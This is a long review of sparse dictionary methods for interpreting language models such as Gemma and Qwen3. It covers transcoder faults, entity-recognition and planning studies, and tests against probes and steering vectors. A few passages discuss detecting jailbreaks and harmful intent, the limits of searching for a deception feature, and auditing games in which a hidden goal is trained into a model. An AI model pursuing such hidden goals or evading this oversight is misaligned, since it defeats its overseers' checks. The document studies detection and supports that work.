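The overlap is much smaller in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, it starts near zero and exceeds half of all activations around the middle of the model.

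Shabalin and Piotrowski found little sign that the remaining latents describe real computation that the model spreads over many neurons. They compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. For Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did the neuron-matching latents on their own. All the other latents together scored about 0.05.

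They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder, 30% of the latents in one dictionary reappeared in the other. With a million, only 2% reappeared, or 22,000, which is close to the 20,480 signed neurons in that layer. In most settings, more than half of the latents that reappeared matched a neuron.

These stability results come from transcoders trained on about half a billion tokens, far fewer than Google normally uses. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with different random seeds, so anyone could repeat the test on better-trained ones. In TopK transcoders, latents that matched no neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions, but in a JumpReLU transcoder, the design Gemma Scope 2 uses, most of the active latents moved far from theirs.

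After pruning, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but only once the researchers had added a linear correction trained partly on those predictions. The transcoders seem to have had no such tuning. On a separate metric for attribution graphs, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored better than the neurons at the usual levels of sparsity.

A transcoder latent gives a cleaner signal than the matching neuron because it fires only about a third as often. The neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent as the latent's, but its weaker ones mix several topics. In one example, Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings to translate the Russian word for "red", and transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a clear "red". The paper leaves open whether the model itself uses such combinations.

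### What better training can fix

Some of these failures are specific to particular dictionaries. Training on more languages would probably improve results on Europarl. The number of inactive latents depends on the training recipe. A JumpReLU CLT trained by Zhuo and colleagues left 41% of its latents inactive, while their TopK version left 3%. TopK also scored almost perfectly on the simpler artificial data, so the other three designs were failing at a solvable problem.

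Matryoshka training is a response to splitting. It treats the dictionary as a set of nested smaller ones and asks each to reconstruct the activation alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents. The early latents have to stay broad because the smallest dictionary contains no others, while the later ones can add detail. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, but still list its effect on splitting as an open question. Matryoshka training's poor result in the artificial test is not decisive, because the features there were independent of one another and the method had no hierarchy of broad and narrow concepts to use.

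End-to-end fine-tuning aims to reduce delta loss. It adds a short phase of training in which the loss also includes the difference between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction inserted, so the dictionary learns to keep what matters for the output. McDougall and colleagues applied this to only a few of their dictionaries. It can reduce the damage from errors, but the new loss doesn't favour one set of units over another.

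Even a seemingly minor choice, such as how to scale the training data, can greatly affect how well an SAE recovers the true features. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data after rescaling it in different ways that kept all the information. In one setting, the right scaling raised the average match with the true features from 0.506 to 0.913. When they generated the data differently, the same scaling did worse than no rescaling, and nobody knows which case applies to a real model.

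Disagreement between dictionaries looks more like a fault of the method. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started one transcoder's encoder from neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. So two very different dictionaries can meet the training goal equally well. Rare features pose a similar problem, because a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples hardly affects the average error. The constant nonlinear error may also come from the method, at least for dictionaries that represent every activation as a short sum of directions.

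### When a partial description is enough

Researchers can still learn something from an incomplete dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 examples. The transcoder latent they selected responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Someone studying one such phrase doesn't need the other latents to be complete or unique, and can test the latent directly by changing it in the real model, whatever the dictionary's FVU.

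This defence works for claims that something is present, but not for claims that something is absent. If a search through a dictionary finds no latent for deception, the feature may still lie in the unexplained part of the activations, be too rare for the dictionary to have learned, or be spread over several latents that nobody recognised. The same limit applies to circuits. An intervention can confirm that a latent contributes to an answer, but it can't rule out other contributors when the dictionary misses a quarter of the MLP outputs.

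## What did researchers learn about the models once the suites existed?

Researchers have used the suites to explain some individual behaviours, such as how a chat model refuses a question about someone it has no facts about, but nobody has explained a whole model. Researchers confirmed some of these explanations by altering the latents involved and checking that the model's answers changed. The three main studies below came out between three months and most of a year after the dictionaries became public, and people who had built or tested the dictionaries did much of the work.

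### The open problems in the Gemma Scope paper

The Gemma Scope paper ends with Neel Nanda's list of 25 open problems that the suite might help solve. Some concern the SAEs themselves, such as whether they find the "true" concepts in a model. Others concern the models, such as how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers, what fine-tuning changes, and what happens during chain of thought, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

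Researchers partly answered the addition problem within five months, but without using the suite. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B on 64 kinds of sum, one for each pairing of number lengths from one to eight digits. They ran the model on one sum and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a different sum, replaced the output of one attention head (one of several that work in parallel in an attention sublayer) with the saved output, and measured how far this restored the first sum's answer. They used 1,000 such pairs for each kind of sum to map the most influential heads. The maps differed sharply between sums of two equally long numbers, sums with a single-digit number, and all other sums, and the researchers concluded that the model switches between algorithms.

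That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads, on the view that MLPs mainly store facts. Later work suggests that MLPs are involved in addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a review by five research groups, report that attribution graphs for addition contain "lookup table" latents, each for a particular combination of inputs. But *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Lindsey and colleagues have seen transcoders "shatter" such shapes, because transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry. The lookup table may therefore be an artifact of the transcoder, with the model adding in some other way. Researchers have not yet settled how Gemma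 2 2B adds.

The same difficulty affects the question about "true" concepts. When a model has to find a rhyme for "bent", its graph contains latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" next to latents for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one feature. The instability and neuron matches in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* make splitting more plausible, but they don't settle this case.

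In August 2025, a year after the suite was released, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that researchers understood very little about reasoning models. They asked how to distinguish a model that rationalizes a preconceived answer from one that simply makes a mistake. Attribution graphs are hard to apply to this question because each graph explains one output token, while a chain of thought can run to thousands. The number of active latents also grows with the length of the text.

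Researchers have had the most success extending circuit-finding to larger models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's free circuit-tracing library, which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion.

| Open problem | Main result | Months after Gemma Scope | State of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
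| How does Gemma 2 2B add? | Different attention heads matter for different digit lengths | 4–5 | Partial, algorithm unknown |
| What does fine-tuning change? | A chat model reuses an existing signal to refuse questions | 3–4 | One mechanism |
| Can circuit-finding extend to larger models? | Software for models up to 14B | 10–15 | Practical up to that size |
| Do SAEs find the "true" concepts? | Many busy transcoder latents match neurons, and few of the rest are stable | 26–27 | Doubtful |
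| What happens during chain of thought? | No general account by August 2025 | 12 | Open |

### Latents for known and unknown names

The fine-tuning result comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of why chat models sometimes invent facts and sometimes admit they don't know. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

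They then applied Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs at every layer to the last token of each name. For every latent *j* they computed a separation score,

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where *f* is the share of entities on which the latent is active. A latent that responds only to famous films could score well on films without having anything to do with knowledge in general. So they took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. Reversing the sign gave them a second latent, for unknown entities. They excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

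Ferrando and colleagues found separate latents for known and unknown entities. For example, a known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-entity latent is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". In the 2B model, the scores for how well latents separate the two groups rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, latents for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and latents for known entities less often.

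The researchers then switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. While the model read the end of each question, they added a multiple of the latent's direction to the residual stream. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to make up an answer about an invented player, Wilson Brown.

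The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, and adding one that large could disturb the model in many ways. In a second test, Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This test adds nothing to the activations, so it is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction to refuse.

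The team also found part of the mechanism in later layers, where certain attention heads collect facts from a name and attend more strongly to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known names, which would keep the model from retrieving facts it has stored. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the team used Llama Scope.

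All the main latents came from dictionaries for the pre-trained models, yet they control refusals in the chat models. Fine-tuning seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. Lieberum and colleagues reported related evidence in the Gemma Scope paper. When they inserted dictionaries for the pre-trained 9B model into its chat version, the loss rose almost as little as with dictionaries trained on the chat version, although reconstruction error was higher. They guessed that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. This may not hold for every model, since the Gemma 4 E4B dictionaries failed badly on chat activations.

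### From Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B

Attribution graphs are meant to trace a whole chain of steps instead of one signal. The best-known example on an open model starts with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have learned only that "capital" and "Dallas" tend to go with "Austin". Both routes give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the output alone which one the model used.

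Hanna and colleagues draw an attribution graph. The software works backwards from the most likely next tokens, using up to ten or stopping once they cover 95% of the probability. After the graph is pruned, a person labels each remaining latent by reading the passages that activate it, then groups latents that seem to have the same function.

The paper links to a public graph, which Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists under Gemma Scope's transcoders. It has these groups:

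| Word in the prompt | Label of the group | Latents | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capital | Capital | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | State | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Dallas | Texas | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| is | Capital cities, or "say a capital city" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| is | Preposition followed by a place name | 2 | 18, 19 |

The prompt never mentions Texas, but six latents for it are active at the word "Dallas". One of them, in layer 20, is active again at "is", where the model has to produce its answer. There the information about Texas combines with the latents for naming a capital city to favour "Austin". The model therefore uses Texas as an intermediate step, but it also takes a shortcut, since Lindsey and colleagues found paths in the graph that run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

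Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas step with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 2.5 million latents that they had trained themselves. They drew a second graph, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found latents for California. Then, on a slightly reworded Dallas question, they multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original value. The model's probability for "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, while "Sacramento", which hadn't been among its top five answers, rose to 30%.

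The intervention shows that latents for a state can decide which capital the model names. Because it used strengths the model would hardly produce by itself, it doesn't show how much the model's normal answer depends on those latents. Setting the Texas latents to zero without adding anything would better compare the two routes.

A second example used Gemma Scope's own transcoders. Given the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the model normally continues in Spanish. Its graph has separate latents for basketball and for Spanish. When the team multiplied the Spanish latents by −2 at every token, the model continued in English about the Boston Celtics. Only the language changed and the subject was still basketball, as expected if the labels are right.

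The Dallas graph can't show why attention carried information about Texas to the last word. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies the same prompt by tracing the signals that cause Gemma 2 2B's attention heads to attend where they do.

### Planning in Qwen3

In the third study, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether models choose a word in advance and prepare for it. They set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write something beforehand that fits the word (backward planning). Earlier studies had often counted a model as planning if researchers could predict its later words from its activations. That test is too weak because later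 words can be predictable when there is nothing to plan, as with a model that always writes "0, 2, 4, 6".

Their simplest test has the model complete sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". They used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which needed "an", and tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

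All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the 14B model did as well on "an", and the two smallest never chose it. The researchers then drew attribution graphs with transcoders of 163,840 latents per layer. In the graph for the accountant sentence, latents for accounting activate latents that raise the probability of "an".

To test these planning latents at scale, the researchers selected them automatically. A latent qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun directly or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. When the researchers set these latents to zero in cases a model had answered correctly, it got fewer of the "an" cases right. When they multiplied the latents by five in cases it had failed, it got many more right. Multiplying random latents gave no such improvement. Neither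 intervention did much when the answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default unless something shifts them to "an".

Hanna and Ameisen found that boosting the planning latents had a much weaker effect when they held all other latents fixed, so most of the effect must pass through intermediate latents such as the ones for saying "an". This is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the direction for "an" and the latent therefore promotes the article without any planning.

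The 4B and 8B models also had planning latents, though testing their answers alone would not have revealed them because the models often failed the task. When the researchers strengthened these latents, the models often chose "an" correctly.

Planning over a longer distance was much rarer. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme at the start of a line and builds the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs show that it chooses the rhyme only near the end of the second line, by taking the sound from the end of the first and finding a word that fits.

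The researchers then replaced the rhyme latents at the end of the first line with latents for a different sound. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they do plan forward. To test for backward planning, where the planned rhyme shapes the words before it, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one. They then had the models complete each line while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the earlier words of the altered line did not make that rhyme any more likely than those of the original.

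That negative result depends on how well the researchers could find rhyme latents. They report that the automatic rule missed a fair number, and a model steered with only some of the right latents might plan less than it normally would. They also found hints of planning a few words ahead. Some latents in the 14B model promoted a specific word, such as "night", early enough for the model to write "in the night", but these appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

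### The delay from suite to finding

With these studies, we can measure a second delay, from a suite's public release to the publication of a finding made with it. Adding the delay between the model's release and the suite's release gives the total time from the model's release to the finding. When a paper is dated only to the month, the delay is again a range.

| Model | Finding | Release to suite | Suite to finding | Total |
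| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Entity latents | 0 days | 93–122 days | 93–122 days |
| Gemma 2 9B | Entity latents | 34 days | 93–122 days | 127–156 days |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Entity latents | 96 days | 5–34 days or more | 101–130 days or more |
| Gemma 2 2B | Two-step reasoning graph | 0 days | 302 days | 302 days |
| Qwen3 4B | Latent planning | At most 127 days | At least 238 days | 336–394 days |

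The Qwen3 row uses a new date for the transcoders. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced graphs for Qwen3 4B on 6 August 2025, and according to the review published with it, the free software also supported the model. The transcoder weights must have been public by then, so the first Qwen3 suite took at most about four months, far less than the year Qwen-Scope took.

Llama's very short second delay should be interpreted with some caution. The entity paper's acknowledgements include anonymous reviewers, so the team may have added the Llama results in a later revision. If the first version already included them, the team had a method from Gemma 2 and only had to repeat it.

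These delays cover only three prominent studies, and someone may have published a smaller finding sooner. The delays may also understate how long an ordinary user would take, because some of the researchers could start before release day. Ferrando and Obeso were among the outside testers of Gemma Scope, and two of their co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped to create it. Hanna helped to train the Qwen3 transcoders before using them to study planning.

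Most of the wait for the Dallas graph was for public software that could trace circuits through transcoders in this way. Anthropic announced the graph software on 29 May 2025 with Gemma 2 2B among its first examples, and those graphs relied on transcoders that Google had published ten months earlier. Even with the software, people still label and group most of the latents by hand, which is the slowest step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of the grouping.

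Even when a suite comes out on the same day as the model, as with Gemma 2 2B, a particular kind of finding can still take most of a year. Research on the model can also continue long afterwards. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of how models store facts, used Gemma 2 2B more than two years after the model's release.

### Is this understanding?

Lindsey and colleagues compare the study of language models to biology. Biologists can predict the course of a disease and design drugs without a complete account of the organism, and they use different models for cells, organs and ecosystems. By that standard, the entity study produced understanding. As expected, its latents also worked on songs outside the original data, and removing one direction changed the model's refusals. The planning study also explained why some models failed and found a change that corrected many of their errors.

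Some explanations may carry over between models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for two-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B resemble those in Claude, a far more capable model. If such similarities are common, a detailed study of a small open model could provide good hypotheses about a large closed one.

The first objection is that each explanation covers little. Lindsey and colleagues themselves describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Researchers would have to combine graphs from many prompts to learn that, and Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to turn several circuits into one account of a task. The labelled groups in the Dallas graph contain 19 of the about 426,000 latents in the transcoders used to make it.

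The choice of prompts is a bigger worry, because researchers tend to publish the graphs that make sense. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, but the review doesn't report how many led to a clear explanation. It does report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Researchers can therefore have good explanations for a few of a model's behaviours while the rest remain mostly unexplained.

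It is also unclear how much of this knowledge required a suite. Sun and colleagues studied addition by patching attention heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's CLT case studies using the model's ordinary neurons and gets similar results. This agreement is some evidence for the original explanation, but it also weakens the claim that outsiders had to wait for dictionaries to learn such things.

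Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should let people do. The entity and planning studies succeed if the aim is to find and adjust a particular mechanism, but outside the behaviours they cover, they offer little help in predicting how a model will respond to an unexamined prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, in which one team trains secret knowledge or a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it with their tools. This would measure understanding on a problem the investigators hadn't chosen.

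## Do the dictionaries beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Simpler methods have done better in most direct comparisons so far. When researchers have labelled examples of the concept they want to detect, an ordinary classifier usually does better than a dictionary. A written instruction also steers a model better than an amplified latent does. Dictionaries have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, although simple methods later matched some of those finds. In 2026 the Qwen team reported six further uses for dictionaries in model development and compared three of them with an alternative.

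These comparisons are relevant to understanding the model because, if the latents match concepts that it uses, a few of them should be enough to detect or change the related behaviour. It is harder to interpret a result where a dictionary does worse than a simpler method. A classifier can detect something perfectly without explaining how the model works, so the dictionary could still be the better explanation.

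### Probes, steering vectors and fair baselines

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. For an activation $x$, it computes $w \cdot x + b$ and counts the concept as present if the result is high enough. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts.

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$. The cheapest way to get one is the difference in means:

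$$v = \text{average of } x \text{ with the concept} \; - \; \text{average of } x \text{ without it}$$

A latent's encoder direction and threshold work like a probe, and its decoder direction works like a steering vector. But SAE training finds these directions without labels, and someone has to pick the right one afterwards.

A fair baseline is a simpler method given the same data, tuned with the same care, and tested on the same unseen examples. Without one, a high score may only mean that the task was easy. Most of the detection scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

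### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, published a test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect when a user wanted something harmful, even if the prompt contained a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

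The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked only how many words a nasty text contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and kinds of harmful-looking but harmless prompts that the training set lacked.

An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar new prompts, but they did worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Gemma Scope's original chat dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own replies, so the team trained them further on real chats. This extra training closed only about half the gap.

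The dictionaries had lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on a Gemma Scope dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Another possible cause is that "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts that depends on the values of whoever labelled the data, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of latents for it.

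### A test on 113 datasets

Detecting harmful intent could simply be a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used the published suites, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. The figures here are for Gemma.

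They imagined a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, by performance on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether results on unseen test data improved. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

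The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression on most of the eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. It hardly responded to the phrase in other languages.

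A weak baseline can make SAE probes look more useful than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes that used only the last token of each prompt, the probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

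### Better dictionaries by which measure?

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Progress on the usual measures may therefore have brought little practical benefit.

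*SAEBench* (2025) reports that many researchers were optimising the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity by default, despite its known limits. To correct this, the benchmark adds tests closer to practical use. One measures how well a few latents can classify text. Another checks whether switching off the latents for one profession impairs detection of that profession more than detection of others.

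Some of these tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran them five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. Scores on one version of the professions test varied by 23% of their average, compared with 0.2% for the steadiest classification test. Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them during training. On some settings of the professions test and of a related test for removing bias, the SAEs scored worse the longer they trained.

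The remaining tests could distinguish very different dictionaries but not similar ones. For four variants of one design, Chanin found that only seven of 34 scores reliably reflected which variant was used, and four of those were the old reconstruction measures. The most reliable practical test was built from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. It can help rank dictionaries, but ordinary probes usually outperform all the dictionaries on those datasets.

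### Steering Gemma 2

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model wrote 144 labelled training examples for each concept. For steering, another model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

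The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
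| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. That should have favoured the SAEs, but the automatic labels were often shallow. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose latents instead, detection improved a great deal, though only to about the level of a classifier that counts words, and steering didn't improve.

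The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered the model worse than the SAE latents did. A direction can therefore separate examples well without much influence on what the model writes, which is a reason not to treat good detection as understanding.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that better labels would have made the SAEs look much better. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B whose activity matched users' tags for the posts. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

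This weakens the original result but doesn't reverse it. The LoRA score was measured using Wu and colleagues' concepts, not the new tags. Prompting scored higher with the simpler tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, and LoRA might have done so too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage and think it is more useful as an experiment than in products. If amplifying a "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, for example, the label is probably right.

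### Google's change of priority

After their test on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. That test alone would not have prompted the decision. Neel Nanda, who led the team, listed three reasons in a later discussion of the post. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, including other groups' work on removing knowledge from models. SAEs had known faults, such as missing features and latents that fail to respond when they should. The few successes also seemed niche or contrived, and a really powerful method should have had obvious uses.

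Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the same discussion that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers, because a rule that uses only a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about, and that he would have been less worried if the dictionaries had lost by a small margin instead of a large one.

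The team still expected SAEs to help with puzzling model behaviour and wanted to keep them available as one tool among several. In December 2025, nine months later, it released Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that the dictionaries would be useful to other researchers. Its more specific reasons were that Gemma 3 was more capable than Gemma 2, so outsiders could study more complex behaviour, and that the new suite was broader and focused more on chat models.

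The team had given up on SAEs as a route to full understanding but still published a new suite, Gemma Scope 2, and the negative results improved it. Smith and colleagues had compared several ways of making chat dictionaries and recommended training on general text first, then briefly on chats, and the team made the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 this way. They had also tested a penalty that removes latents active on a large share of tokens, because such latents are often hard to interpret, and the new suite used a penalty for the same purpose.

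### Finding what nobody was looking for

Researchers have to name a concept before they can train a linear probe for it, but they can search a dictionary without a particular concept in mind. Nanda thought most of the interesting uses of SAEs were of this kind, where people use them to find hypotheses to test.

In the harmful-intent project, for example, the team looked for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts and found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. The dictionaries therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem without them, but it didn't try to find it with a simpler method.

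Kantamneni and colleagues did try a simpler method on a similar problem. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent that distinguished the two well responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

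The dictionary did better on a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and inspection showed that the latent was often right. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences then contradicted a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression also flagged some of the bad labels, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. That makes sense, because the classifier had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without any labels.

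Marks gives two more cases where simple methods also worked well. The first is an auditing game he helped run, the kind of hidden-goal test that Lindsey and colleagues recommend. SAEs had seemed strong there, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative. In the second, researchers removed gender bias from a classifier of professions by switching off latents they judged to be about gender, without the gender-labelled examples that most methods would require. Later work found that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks still expects SAEs to help where no such shortcut exists, but showing this would require a harder test.

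### Qwen-Scope's applications

The Qwen team published the broadest set of practical results along with its suite. *Qwen-Scope* describes six uses, but compares only the last three in this table with a competing method.

| Use | Main result | Alternative tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Suppressing one latent removed stray Chinese from an English reply | None |
| Benchmark analysis | Rank correlation of about 0.85 with measured redundancy | None |
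| Toxicity classification | F1 above 0.90 in English | No trained classifier |
| Safety training data | 77.75% accuracy | 72.00% with untargeted synthetic data |
| Unwanted language switching, Qwen3 1.7B | Stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% of replies | 0.66% with reinforcement learning, 0.53% with a penalty |
| Endless repetition | Large, fast reduction | Small reduction with ordinary reinforcement learning |

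The steering results are individual examples, so they can't show how often the method works. The other group at Alibaba that trained Qwen3 dictionaries, He and colleagues, steered refusals and compared their chosen latents with a random latent and with no steering. Those controls can show that the choice of latent matters, but not that steering with a latent works better than steering with a difference-in-means vector.

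The team recorded which latents were active at the end of each benchmark question. If further questions activate few new latents, the benchmark is probably redundant. The team compared this with a direct measure of redundancy, based on how few questions are needed to rank 26 model checkpoints in the same order as the full benchmark does. The two measures agreed well across 17 benchmarks. Judging by the latents, MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, also appears to cover 63% of what the simpler GSM8K tests, while GSM8K covers only 10% of what MATH tests. The number of questions would have been a useful baseline, since large benchmarks may tend to look redundant on both measures. The team mentions exceptions to that pattern but gives no correlation for size alone.

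The toxicity classifier flags a text if any of a few chosen latents is active anywhere in it. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that it flags. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging everything would score 0.67, and a score above 0.90 is clearly useful. But the team chose the latents with 4,000 labelled examples per language, which would also have been enough to train a linear probe. After the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, that is the obvious comparison to want. (The latents do have the advantage that a person can see which one caused a text to be flagged.)

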